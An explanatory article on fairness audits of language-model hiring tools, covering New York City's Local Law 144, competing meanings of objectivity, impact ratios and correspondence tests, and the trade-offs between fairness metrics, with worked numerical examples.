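# Fairness audits of language models: whether they can be objective, and how audit tools are combined

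## What a fairness audit does, and what it would mean for one to be objective

A fairness audit is a documented test of whether a system treats groups of people unfairly by a stated standard. Researchers worked out ways to audit recruitment software, online search and medical diagnosis before they turned to language models, which are harder to audit because they have no single purpose. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues explain in *Auditing Large Language Models* (2023) that people can use this one ability for summarising, translating and many other tasks, and that other companies adapt the model to their own needs. Because the risks of such a model are hard to judge apart from the setting in which people use it, a fairness audit concerns a scenario, meaning one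 particular use with its task, its users and the people it affects.

### What an audit adds to ordinary testing

Much of the testing that developers do on their own models is not auditing. Mökander and colleagues define auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering and weighing evidence and communicating the result to the people concerned. *AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as an evaluation that is independent of the system's development and serves accountability. Because both definitions require independence, a developer's own score on a public benchmark meets neither, even if the developer ran the test carefully.

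An audit also needs a standard of fairness, which is a rule for which differences between groups count as unfair and how large they may be. The audit's verdict is its conclusion about whether the system meets that standard. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) point out that bias is always relative to something, even when that something is left unstated. They cite a survey by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of it. In hiring, a law or a protected attribute such as race can supply the standard from outside. They argue that open-ended conversation has no such external standard, because there is no decision to audit.

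Somebody then has to act on the verdict. According to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software for DNA evidence, the most important part is that the audited organisation must face consequences or otherwise answer for the findings. A badly designed audit can do harm at this point by lending credibility to a system that does not deserve it.

Aviation has had established audit practices for decades. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) lists what they require: external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the level at which the fault would occur. The paper also reviews 58 documents on audits of how AI components work together and finds large gaps in these areas. The last requirement also applies to fairness audits. If the concern is a hiring product, the auditor has to test the product and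 not only the model inside it.

### Who audits whom

The auditee is the organisation whose system is audited. It may be the developer of a model, a firm that builds a product on the model, or an employer that uses the product. The auditor may be a team inside that organisation, a consultant it hires, or an outsider such as a university researcher.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that there are degrees of independence. They write about AI agents, but their scale fits any audit. At the lowest level, the auditee reviews itself. At the second, another team in the same reporting line does the audit. At the third, the auditee pays a separate organisation to do it. At the highest, someone other than the auditee appoints and pays the auditor, who has access rights it can enforce. They report that the auditee pays for most third-party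 audits of algorithms.

Outside auditors have less to gain from a good result, but they may not see as much of the model. Developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, and researchers who probe a model risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

### An example: screening job applications

Suppose an employer receives more applications than its staff can read, so it buys a product built on a language model. The model briefly summarizes each application and scores it from 1 to 10, and the employer offers a phone interview to everyone who scores 7 or more. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women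 and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

Say that 200 applicants belong to group A and 150 to group B, and that 80 of the first and 45 of the second get an interview. Demographic parity is the condition that each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

One fairness condition requires groups A and B to have equal selection rates. If 80 of the 200 members of group A are selected (40%) and 45 of the 150 members of group B are selected (30%), the rates differ by 10 percentage points, so the condition fails.

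The impact ratio expresses the same difference as a proportion:

> impact ratio of a group = its selection rate ÷ the rate of the group selected most often
>
> Group A: 40% ÷ 40% = 1.
>
> Group B: 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75.

Both are metrics, formulas that turn a system's outputs into a number, and they can give quite different impressions of the same outputs. If the employer interviewed only 4% of group A and 3% of group B, the impact ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would shrink to one percentage point.

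Real applicants differ in more than their group, so neither number shows what caused the difference. A correspondence test removes the other differences by using pairs of applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name. The auditor submits both applications in each pair and counts how often the decisions differ. Economists developed the method to study human employers. Gao and colleagues recount a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan with job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, in which distinctively White names drew about 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones.

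Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on fourteen language models. They instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and to answer yes or no to invented candidates for real American job postings, 24,024 pairs in all. Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer cancel out, so the gap depends only on the pairs that split:

The gap is the number of pairs where only the White-named candidate gets a yes, minus the number where only the Black-named candidate does, divided by the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

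GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the oldest model in the set. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names, and most favoured the other names, by up to 3.01 points. A product could also pass this test but fail demographic parity, for instance by marking down career breaks that one group has more often. When definitions of fairness conflict like this, the auditor has to choose between them.

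Whether a gap of 2.12 points passes an audit depends on the requirement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines compliance in general terms as g(f) ≤ 0, where f is the system and g is the property that the auditor tests. If the requirement is that the gap stay within a tolerance of t points, then g(f) is the gap minus t. GPT-3.5-turbo passes with t = 3 and fails with t = 1.

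At t = 2 the result is less clear, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap, 1.82 to 2.43, includes 2. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) distinguish between an auditor who wants to avoid declaring a violation where there is none and one who wants to avoid missing a violation. Given the same data, the first auditor would not flag the model here, and the second would.

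### What people mean by "objective"

Calling an audit objective invites others to trust it. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2004) argues that every use of the word does this. She distinguishes eight senses of objectivity, each a matter of degree and none reducible to another. Several of these senses appear in arguments about audits.

One meaning of objectivity is that the auditor should have no stake in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns safety and security audits, proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people who move between industry and auditing observe a cooling-off period. Douglas's nearest sense, detached objectivity, requires that nobody use what they want to be true in place of evidence. An auditor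 can meet either standard without the other, since a paid consultant may follow the evidence scrupulously and an unpaid campaigner may be determined to find discrimination.

Others look for objectivity in a procedure whose rules leave no room for choice, so that the result does not depend on who applies them. Anyone who divides 30% by 40% gets the same ratio, just as anyone with the answer key gives a multiple-choice test the same mark. The historian Theodore Porter, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* summarises, argued that officials turn to such rules when they lack the standing to defend their own judgement.

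Douglas warns that rules of this kind remove individual judgement but not values, which move into the choice of inputs and thresholds. Somebody had to decide that a score of 7 earns an interview, and must also decide how low the impact ratio may fall. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026), on an AI tool for auditing websites, uses "procedural objectivity" in a weaker sense, to describe a method whose every step another researcher can inspect. It adds that this does not establish that the model is unbiased or correct.

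Another sense of objectivity is agreement between auditors. Suppose three auditors read the hiring model's summaries and look for demeaning language. Douglas gives their agreement more weight if no rulebook forces it, though they may still share a blind spot. Disagreement can also be legitimate. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates plain errors, such as lapses of attention, from cases in which several readings are valid. For example, people can understand "I hate boomers" perfectly well and differ over whether it is hate speech. Adding judges may also add less independent evidence than one would expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine language-model judges from seven families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes.

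A single auditor can look for agreement between methods, which Douglas calls convergent objectivity. If a correspondence test, the selection rates of real applicants and interviews with recruiters all support the same finding, it is harder to dismiss that finding as a product of any one method, provided the methods do not share a source of error. Agreement has to be tested in each case. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did so in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* by having models rate, accept or reject, and rank the same applications.

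The most demanding idea of objectivity is that an audit involves no value judgements at all. Douglas thinks this is a mistake, because values properly help decide what to investigate and whether it is worse to accuse a fair system or clear an unfair one. Hiding those decisions only shields them from criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Betz the reply that scientists can largely avoid value judgements if they state their uncertainty carefully. An auditor could publish the 2.12-point gap with its interval and leave the verdict to others. This is a good answer for the verdict, but someone still chose to compare Black and White names rather than, say, younger and older applicants, and Betz's proposal does not address choices made that early.

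### Strong objectivity

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), the philosopher Sandra Harding argued that the usual ideal of objectivity is too weak. She argued that ordinary scientific method catches the values on which researchers differ, because colleagues challenge one another, but misses the values they all share. If the research community excludes the people harmed by a shared assumption, the assumption is likely to survive. Strong objectivity, as she called it, requires researchers to examine themselves as critically as the thing they study, including their choice of problems and what they took for granted.

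A modest version of this is already in use. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) states that its authors all work at a large American university and speak English as a primary language, and that this shaped their focus on English dialects. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) went further by asking 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of short texts and say which parts of their own background were relevant to each rating. The exercise encouraged the workers to deliberate more slowly and be more aware of the limits of their own views, but it was also emotionally demanding.

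Harding asks for more than disclosure. She thinks a fully critical study of a research community has to start from the perspective of people that community has marginalised. For the hiring product, that might mean starting with what rejected applicants say went wrong, before anyone picks a metric.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three objections: it is doubtful that race and gender do much to shape theories in physics, that non-scientists should have as much authority as trained scientists, or that this kind of inquiry gives more reliable results. The first has little force against fairness audits, which are often about race and gender. The objection about reliability does apply to them, and Harding herself claims only that such a starting point is necessary, not sufficient.

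An audit can have some of these qualities and lack others. For example, a regulator might appoint the auditor of the hiring product, fix the formula and set the lowest acceptable impact ratio at 0.7. The auditor would have no stake in the outcome, every competent auditor would calculate a ratio of 0.75, and the product would pass. It would fail if the regulator had chosen 0.8, and no calculation can settle which threshold to choose. A team inside the company that examined its own assumptions and began with the rejected applicants would come closer to Harding's ideal, but it would have an obvious stake in the outcome. A claim that an audit is objective therefore needs checking separately for each sense of the word, at the step where someone makes it. The natural one to check first is the claim that a fixed rule leaves the auditor nothing to decide.

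## What fixed rules settle and what they leave to the auditor

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of that claim because it prescribes the formula. An employer in the city may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Before enforcement began, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection revised its implementing rule after each of two public hearings, CIO Dive reported. The law was still in force in November 2026, when *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) cited its audit requirement as current.

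### Local Law 144, step by step

The table shows what the law settles and what it leaves open. It draws on the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) and on research by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

| Step | What the law fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | Whether a given tool does so, which the employer judges |
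| Auditor | Independent of the employer and the vendor | Training, and who pays |
| Groups | Sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations | Age, disability, pregnancy, and any group under 2% of the data |
| Metric | Selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratio | In practice, which groups may serve as the comparison |
| Data | Past applicants, or test data if there are too few | How to build test data, and how far to pool employers' records |
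| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | The format, and whether old audits stay online |
| Verdict | Nothing | How low a ratio may fall |

Before there is an auditor, the employer decides whether the law applies to its tool. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it above every other criterion or lets it overrule a human conclusion. They clearly cover the employer in the running example, who interviews everyone with a score of 7 or more. If a recruiter read each application and treated the score as one factor among several, the employer could decide that the law did not apply. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* gives this discretion as one reason for low compliance. Gerchick and colleagues cite a search by Wright and colleagues, who found only 13 separate audit reports and called the situation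 "null compliance". When an employer has posted nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the law or falls outside it.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools for particular jobs. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Eleven auditing organisations appear in the collection, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports. An auditor counts as independent here if it is separate from both the employer and the vendor, even if one of them pays for the audit.

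The auditor also does not have to try out the tool, because a spreadsheet of past applicants and their scores is enough to calculate every figure New York's law requires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs of their own choosing and see the outputs. A correspondence test depends on this access.

### How one formula gives different numbers

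The auditor has to decide what to put into the impact ratio. Under the law, the ratio for a tool that selects applicants compares the share of each group that the tool advances. For a tool that scores applicants, it compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The product in the example scores applicants, and the employer uses a cut-off to select whom to interview. Suppose that 105 of the 200 applicants in group A and 70 of the 150 in group B score above the median. The scoring rates are 52.5% and 46.7%, so group B's impact ratio is 0.89, while its ratio for interviews is 0.75. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the employer's cut-off is higher than the median.

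If the data also includes a group C of six applicants, three of whom get interviews, its rate of 50% is the highest, and dividing by it lowers group B's ratio from 0.75 to 0.60. Because group C makes up less than 2% of the data, an auditor may leave its ratio out of the report, but two auditors could still disagree about whether to divide the other groups' rates by group C's. A ratio can't be above 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits. Most of these cases came from different readings of which groups to include.

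Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. American regulators have a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, but without a pass mark, none of these audits could fail. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the 386 ratios in their smaller collection exceeded 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a single low ratio among dozens puts an audit in the 53%.

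Applicants who do not state their race or sex drop out of the ratios altogether, and 83% of audits had some applicants of this kind. To see how much they could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assigned all x of them to one group and calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that group could then have:

> selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

If 50 more people had applied to the employer without stating their group, group B's rate could be anywhere from 22.5% (45 ÷ 200) to 47.5% (95 ÷ 200). Dividing by group A's 40% gives an impact ratio between 0.56 and 1.19. In the published audits, the lower bound was under 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. This bound assumes the worst case, and the researchers concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. If the missing applicants resemble those whose group is known, the share of ratios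 under 0.8 falls to 28%.

The auditor's choice of data can make the formula meaningless. About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants and 16% used test data, while the rest did not make clear which they used. One auditor produced test data by generating applicants' scores at random, which gives every group roughly the same rate whatever the tool does. The law also lets auditors pool real records from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

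Some auditors supply a verdict that the rules leave out. One stated that tools had "passed", including some for which most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor gave a failing verdict. In research by Groves and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, audit providers reported trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law was so open to interpretation that bad actors could pick convenient results.

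Public inspectors have also differed over the same documents. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law up to June of that year "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the Department had checked 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. Ambiguity in the law may explain only part of the difference. The Department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations. The Department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

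### The case for stricter standards

A better rule would fix much of this. The city could define the comparison group in one sentence and specify how to treat missing data. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public archive, a standard machine-readable format, and a ban on overwriting old audits.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, propose modeling the whole procedure on financial auditing, in which an outside accountant checks a company's statements against accepted standards. In their "criterion audit", an independent external auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a law. The auditor checks the system against a list of observable conditions, all of which it must satisfy. Each condition must be precise enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from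 the available evidence. The list and at least part of the result must be public. The proposal also calls for standard training and accreditation, which New York's law leaves out.

Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays but strict safeguards prevent conflicts of interest. They prefer that the auditee test its own system and submit the evidence, and that the auditor judge how well it did so. They argue that people who carry out a test may lack the distance to judge its rigour, but admit that direct testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping. In the hiring example, the vendor would choose which invented applications to submit, and the auditor would check whether the vendor's procedure for choosing them met the criteria.

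All six authors list an affiliation with BABL AI, one of the three firms behind most of the New York reports, so they have both experience of these audits and a commercial interest in them. Their argument is still good as far as consistency goes. Two trained auditors with the same file and the same precise list should usually reach the same verdict, which New York's law does not ensure. But people still have to write the list and check the auditors. Lam and colleagues cite Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, on the "regress of mistrust", in which trust shifts from the organisation to its auditors, who then need auditing themselves. This has begun to happen in New York, where a state official has reviewed a city agency's review of private auditors' reports.

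Certification would go further by attaching a seal to systems that pass. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Freiberger and Buchmann, 2024) uses interviews with 14 specialists, twelve from industry and two with an academic background, to work out what such a certificate should cover. It lists six main criteria with 18 subdivisions, ranging from project planning and training data to monitoring after release. A single certificate would be hard to write, because nine interviewees said that fairness depends on the use, and the interviewees did not all define fairness the same way. Some wanted equal rates among comparable people, while others wanted a decision to stay the same when only a person's group changes.

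Some interviewees doubted that the certifying body could be neutral. One said its region, political system and founders could affect its assessments. Two mentioned its place in the economic system, which would include its dependence on the companies it certifies. Two others worried that its auditors might all have the same professional background. Only a few people raised these concerns, and Freiberger and Buchmann did not test whether auditors from different places or professions reach different verdicts. The same concern applies to their own criteria, since 13 of the 14 interviews were in German and nearly all the interviewees worked in technology.

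The European Union's AI Act would make assessment compulsory much more widely than New York's law does. It requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems, and certain organisations that use these systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed the relevant requirements while it completed standards and guidance. An auditor hoping to test a hiring product against finished European standards therefore has to wait. The Act requires organisations to identify the groups affected by a system, but it encourages them to involve those groups only "where appropriate".

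### When affected people judge

Involving the people affected would address the worry that auditors all come from the same background. It would also add judgement to the audit rather than remove it, which raises the question of whether lay judgement is more than personal taste.

Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues argue in *Beyond Bias Detection* (2026) that it is. They analysed the answers of 110 people, recruited online through Prolific, about 13 public-sector systems, such as software that allocates public housing or detects immigration fraud. After a short video on AI bias and a worked example featuring a fictional social worker, each participant assessed up to three systems, rating how risky a mistake would be and naming the groups that the system might harm. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the participants showed "principled subjectivity", meaning that they applied stable values but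 adapted their judgement to the case.

The participants clearly adapted their ratings to the system, giving immigration fraud detection an average risk of 4.33 on a five-point scale and a system for optimising renewable energy 3.20. The evidence for stable values is weaker. Differences between people accounted for about 37% of the variation in ratings, which shows that some people consistently saw more risk than others. But the participants had also filled in a questionnaire about their values, and none of the values the researchers tested predicted the ratings. The consistency therefore does not show which principle, if any, each person was applying.

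The researchers also compared the participants' answers with their own. Each step up the researchers' five-point severity scale raised the participants' risk rating by only 0.14 points. In 81.5% of responses, a participant named at least one group that the researchers expected, but on average participants named only about half of the expected groups. They often missed parents, older or younger people, and women or men as a group. This is a reason for caution about audits that rely on lay reviewers alone, although the researchers' list was itself a judgement. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that their crowdworkers were standing in for the people whom such systems affect, and that the social worker's example may have steered participants towards social inequality.

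People without technical training can also set the standard. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked them to do this for a credit-rating scenario with records of 1,000 loan applicants. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, each participant chose which of 20 features should not lead to unfair outcomes, picked or invented a metric for each, and set the largest deviation they would accept. Specialists who use these records usually examine age, gender and foreign-worker status. The 26 people in the analysis chose six features on average, and 15 people included whether the applicant had a telephone.

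None of the 26 participants chose demographic parity, one of the metrics that specialists use most. The most popular choice was counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision to stay the same when only one feature changes, the same idea behind a correspondence test. Twenty participants also used different metrics for different features. For some of the most common combinations, they tolerated average deviations of about 3% to 6%, compared with the 10% or 20% usual among specialists. Luo and colleagues describe these limits as stricter, but the comparison is loose because a change in 5% of decisions is a different quantity from a 5% shortfall in an impact ratio.

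The fairness criteria people propose evidently depend on which kinds the researchers allow. Researchers in the first study recruited 30 people but left four out of the analysis because those four thought fairness meant judging applicants by their ability to repay, not comparing outcomes. A follow-up, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), let 18 people write rules about how the model reaches decisions as well as about the results. Of their 47 criteria, only 15 simply applied an existing metric, while 18 concerned the process, for instance that the model should not use gender at all. Demographic parity did appear this time, usually combined with counterfactual fairness.

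A bigger crowd might smooth out such differences. Alexander and colleagues tried this with AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. They had a language model play invented people who differed in race, gender identity or political ideology, and gave each one a choice between two actions in an everyday situation, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The groups' choices differed significantly in 506 situations. Because the researchers searched for such cases and reworked situations that showed no difference, the total doesn't show how common these biases are. Then 500 American adults compared pairs drawn from 306 of the cases and chose which case in each pair should be reviewed first, making 8,010 choices in all.

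When different participants saw the same pair of cases, they agreed 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A statistical ranking model still found a pattern in the pooled choices. It identified 36 cases with clearly high priority and 34 with clearly low priority, while randomly shuffled choices produced about 17 such cases on average. Participants gave more weight to cases with serious consequences and to those in which every member of a group had acted alike. The size of the difference between groups affected their choices only for political ideology.

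The crowd's explanations are a reason not to treat its ranking as final. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, but another found it realistic. In another case, all the non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones, and the crowd ranked this case 276th of 306. Alexander and colleagues conclude that people can overlook a stereotype because they believe it. They recommend that auditors use crowd rankings to guide further investigation, record dissenting views and deliberately include members of the communities that a case portrays.

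That last recommendation matters because none of these studies recruited people whom the system in question had turned down, and Harding's strong objectivity starts with those people. The participants in the loan studies came closest, since many had applied for loans. For the hiring product, a general crowd could easily vote down a complaint that only a few rejected applicants would recognise.

### When the goal is fixed before the audit

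An audit can follow every rule, consult affected people and still miss the harm. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* makes a broad version of this criticism, calling current audits "legitimation theater". A company pays for the audit, so the auditor has a reason to choose metrics that the company will pass. The report then serves as proof of diligence, even if nobody has to act on it. The post proposes that affected communities help write a system's documentation, and that people have the right to contest decisions and obtain a remedy.

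The New York record supports part of this charge, particularly the results from the auditor that published only passes. It also shows that weak audits can have some value. More than half of the published audits contained a ratio below 0.8, which employers had little reason to advertise. Outside researchers could find the flaws because the law required employers to publish the reports.

Ragnedda and Ruiu focus on the choice of what the system should predict, which is made before the audit. Their example is software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care by predicting their future health costs. Less money had historically gone to Black patients than to white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. According to 2019 research, replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have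 raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted costs accurately could have approved it.

They propose that audits include a "power test" with four questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains from it and who bears its errors, and who can contest its decisions. The first question would require the auditee to name any stand-in measure, such as cost used in place of need, and explain why it represents the real goal.

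One objection is that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to others. A precise scope also makes audits easier to compare, which is partly why Lam and colleagues restrict theirs to compliance with a stated framework. An auditor who could reject any goal would also have far more discretion than one who calculates ratios. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not replace legislators, courts or affected communities, but they argue that the goal is already a policy choice and that treating it as a technical specification protects it from criticism. They want the auditor to record the choice and who made it, so that others can challenge it.

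This answer is persuasive, and the health-care case also supports it. Researchers discovered the problem by checking whether patients with the same score were equally sick, a standard the software's designers had not set. In the hiring example, an auditor could ask who decided what the 1-to-10 score should represent, such as resemblance to past employees or expected time in the job, and then test how each alternative would change the interview rates of groups A and B. A rule can require both steps, but it cannot settle which of those qualities makes someone a good applicant.

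## Choosing what counts as unfair

Suppose the employer does decide what makes someone a good applicant, and the auditor can find out which applicants fit that description. The auditor can then compare more than selection rates. Three other standards of fairness are in wide use:

- **Equal true-positive rates.** Qualified applicants have the same chance of an interview in each group.
- **Equal false-positive rates.** Unqualified applicants have the same chance of an interview in each group.
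- **Equal precision.** Of the applicants who get an interview, the same share is qualified in each group. Statisticians also call this share the positive predictive value, or PPV.

Each of these sounds reasonable, and so does demographic parity, but a system can rarely meet all four.

### One system, four standards

In a larger hypothetical pool of applicants, each group has 1,000 people, with 500 qualified in group A and 200 in group B. In each group, the product selects 80% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of the people it selects are qualified.

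| | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 | |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 40 | |
| True-positive rate | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% | Yes |
| Precision | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% | Yes |
| False-positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% | No |
| Selection rate | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% | No |

The vendor could truthfully report that the product is equally good at finding talent in both groups. A critic could also truthfully reply that an unqualified person from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified person from group B, and that the impact ratio is only 0.4.

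Better engineering would not remove the conflict unless it made the product nearly perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an identity ties the rates together:

> FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate (the share of a group that is qualified), and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The formula gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. Two groups with the same TPR and PPV but different base rates must have different FPRs, unless the system never selects an unqualified person.

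Fixing one failure therefore causes another. The product could raise group B's false-positive rate to 20% by selecting 160 of its unqualified applicants, but precision for the group would drop to 50%. To reach demographic parity at 50%, it would have to select 500 people from group B, which has 200 qualified members, so precision could not exceed 40%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified. Qualified people must have the same average score in both groups, and so must unqualified people. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

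The example shows why. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x the average score of unqualified people. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of qualified members:

> Group A: 500x + 500y = 500, so x = 1 − y
>
> Group B: 800x + 200y = 200, so 4x = 1 − y

Both lines can be true only if x = 0 and y = 1, meaning the system identifies exactly who is qualified.

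This conflict was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found support for both claims. Among them, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so software with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

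Base rates can be disputed too. Records of reoffending usually count new arrests, which depend partly on where the police look. If an employer counts people as qualified when past managers rated them highly, any prejudice in those ratings affects the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the precision. Selection rates do not depend on such labels, which is a reason to prefer demographic parity when the labels are suspect.

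### How much the conflict matters in practice

*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues that people have read too much into these theorems. If an auditor tolerates small differences, many models can have nearly equal false-positive rates, false-negative rates and precision across groups at once, even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) makes the same argument and cites experiments on 18 real-world datasets.

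The identity confirms this. If 400 people in group B were qualified instead of 200, and TPR and PPV were both 90%, the false-positive rates would be 10% and 6.7%. An auditor who allowed a gap of five points would pass the product on all three standards, but not in the original example, where the gap is 15 points. An approximate version of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers both cases. The closer a system comes to meeting all three conditions, the closer the groups' base rates must be to equal or its predictions to perfect. How serious the conflict is therefore depends on the groups, the system's accuracy and the size of the tolerance.

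When the conflict is serious, the auditor can ask whom each kind of error harms. A defendant may lose their freedom because of a false positive in COMPAS, while a false positive in hiring gives an applicant an undeserved phone call. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) credits Hardt, Price and Srebro with two standards. Equalized odds requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates, and a looser standard requires only equal true-positive rates. The looser standard suits cases where false negatives are the greater worry. Hiring seems to be one, because a qualified applicant whom the product screens out loses the chance of a job. But employers seldom learn whether the people they rejected were qualified, so the auditor would need other evidence, such as expert ratings of a sample of rejected applications.

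Lawmakers have mostly left open which definition of fairness to use. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires organisations to detect bias without naming a metric, and that Colorado requires reasonable care without defining it. New York's impact ratio measures demographic parity, but a tool that scores well on it can still discriminate in other ways. The paper recommends that vendors disclose which definition of fairness their tools optimise for. Researchers have not agreed on a metric either. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) cites a survey of 22 studies of hiring algorithms that used 21 different metrics. On average, each metric appeared in fewer than two of the studies.

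### One dataset, three methods

Auditors who use ready-made software may not notice that they are choosing a standard. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024), in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand...*, compared two open-source toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas, with the impact ratio from New York's law. They trained simple models on American census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. These are some of their results for white and non-white people:

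| Method | What it compares | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | Difference in rates of a favourable prediction | −0.072 | No bias |
| AI Fairness 360 | Ratio of the same rates | 1.56 | Bias |
| AI Fairness 360 | Difference in true-positive rates | −0.012 | No bias |
| Aequitas | Ratio of rates of a favourable prediction | 0.64 | Failed |
| Aequitas | Ratio of false-negative rates | 1.03 | Passed |
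| New York City | Impact ratio | 0.614 | Bias |

The top two rows compare the same two rates. A difference of 7.2 points and a ratio of 1.56 imply that the models predicted a high income for about 20% of white people and 13% of non-white people. AI Fairness 360 passes the difference but fails the ratio. Aequitas inverts the ratio, giving 0.64 instead of 1.56.

The researchers chose the "bias" label for New York's ratio, since the law sets no pass mark. That ratio comes from a separate part of the data. On the data the toolkits used, the researchers report an impact ratio of 0.369, which is hard to reconcile with Aequitas's 0.64. The disagreement within AI Fairness 360 does not depend on this figure.

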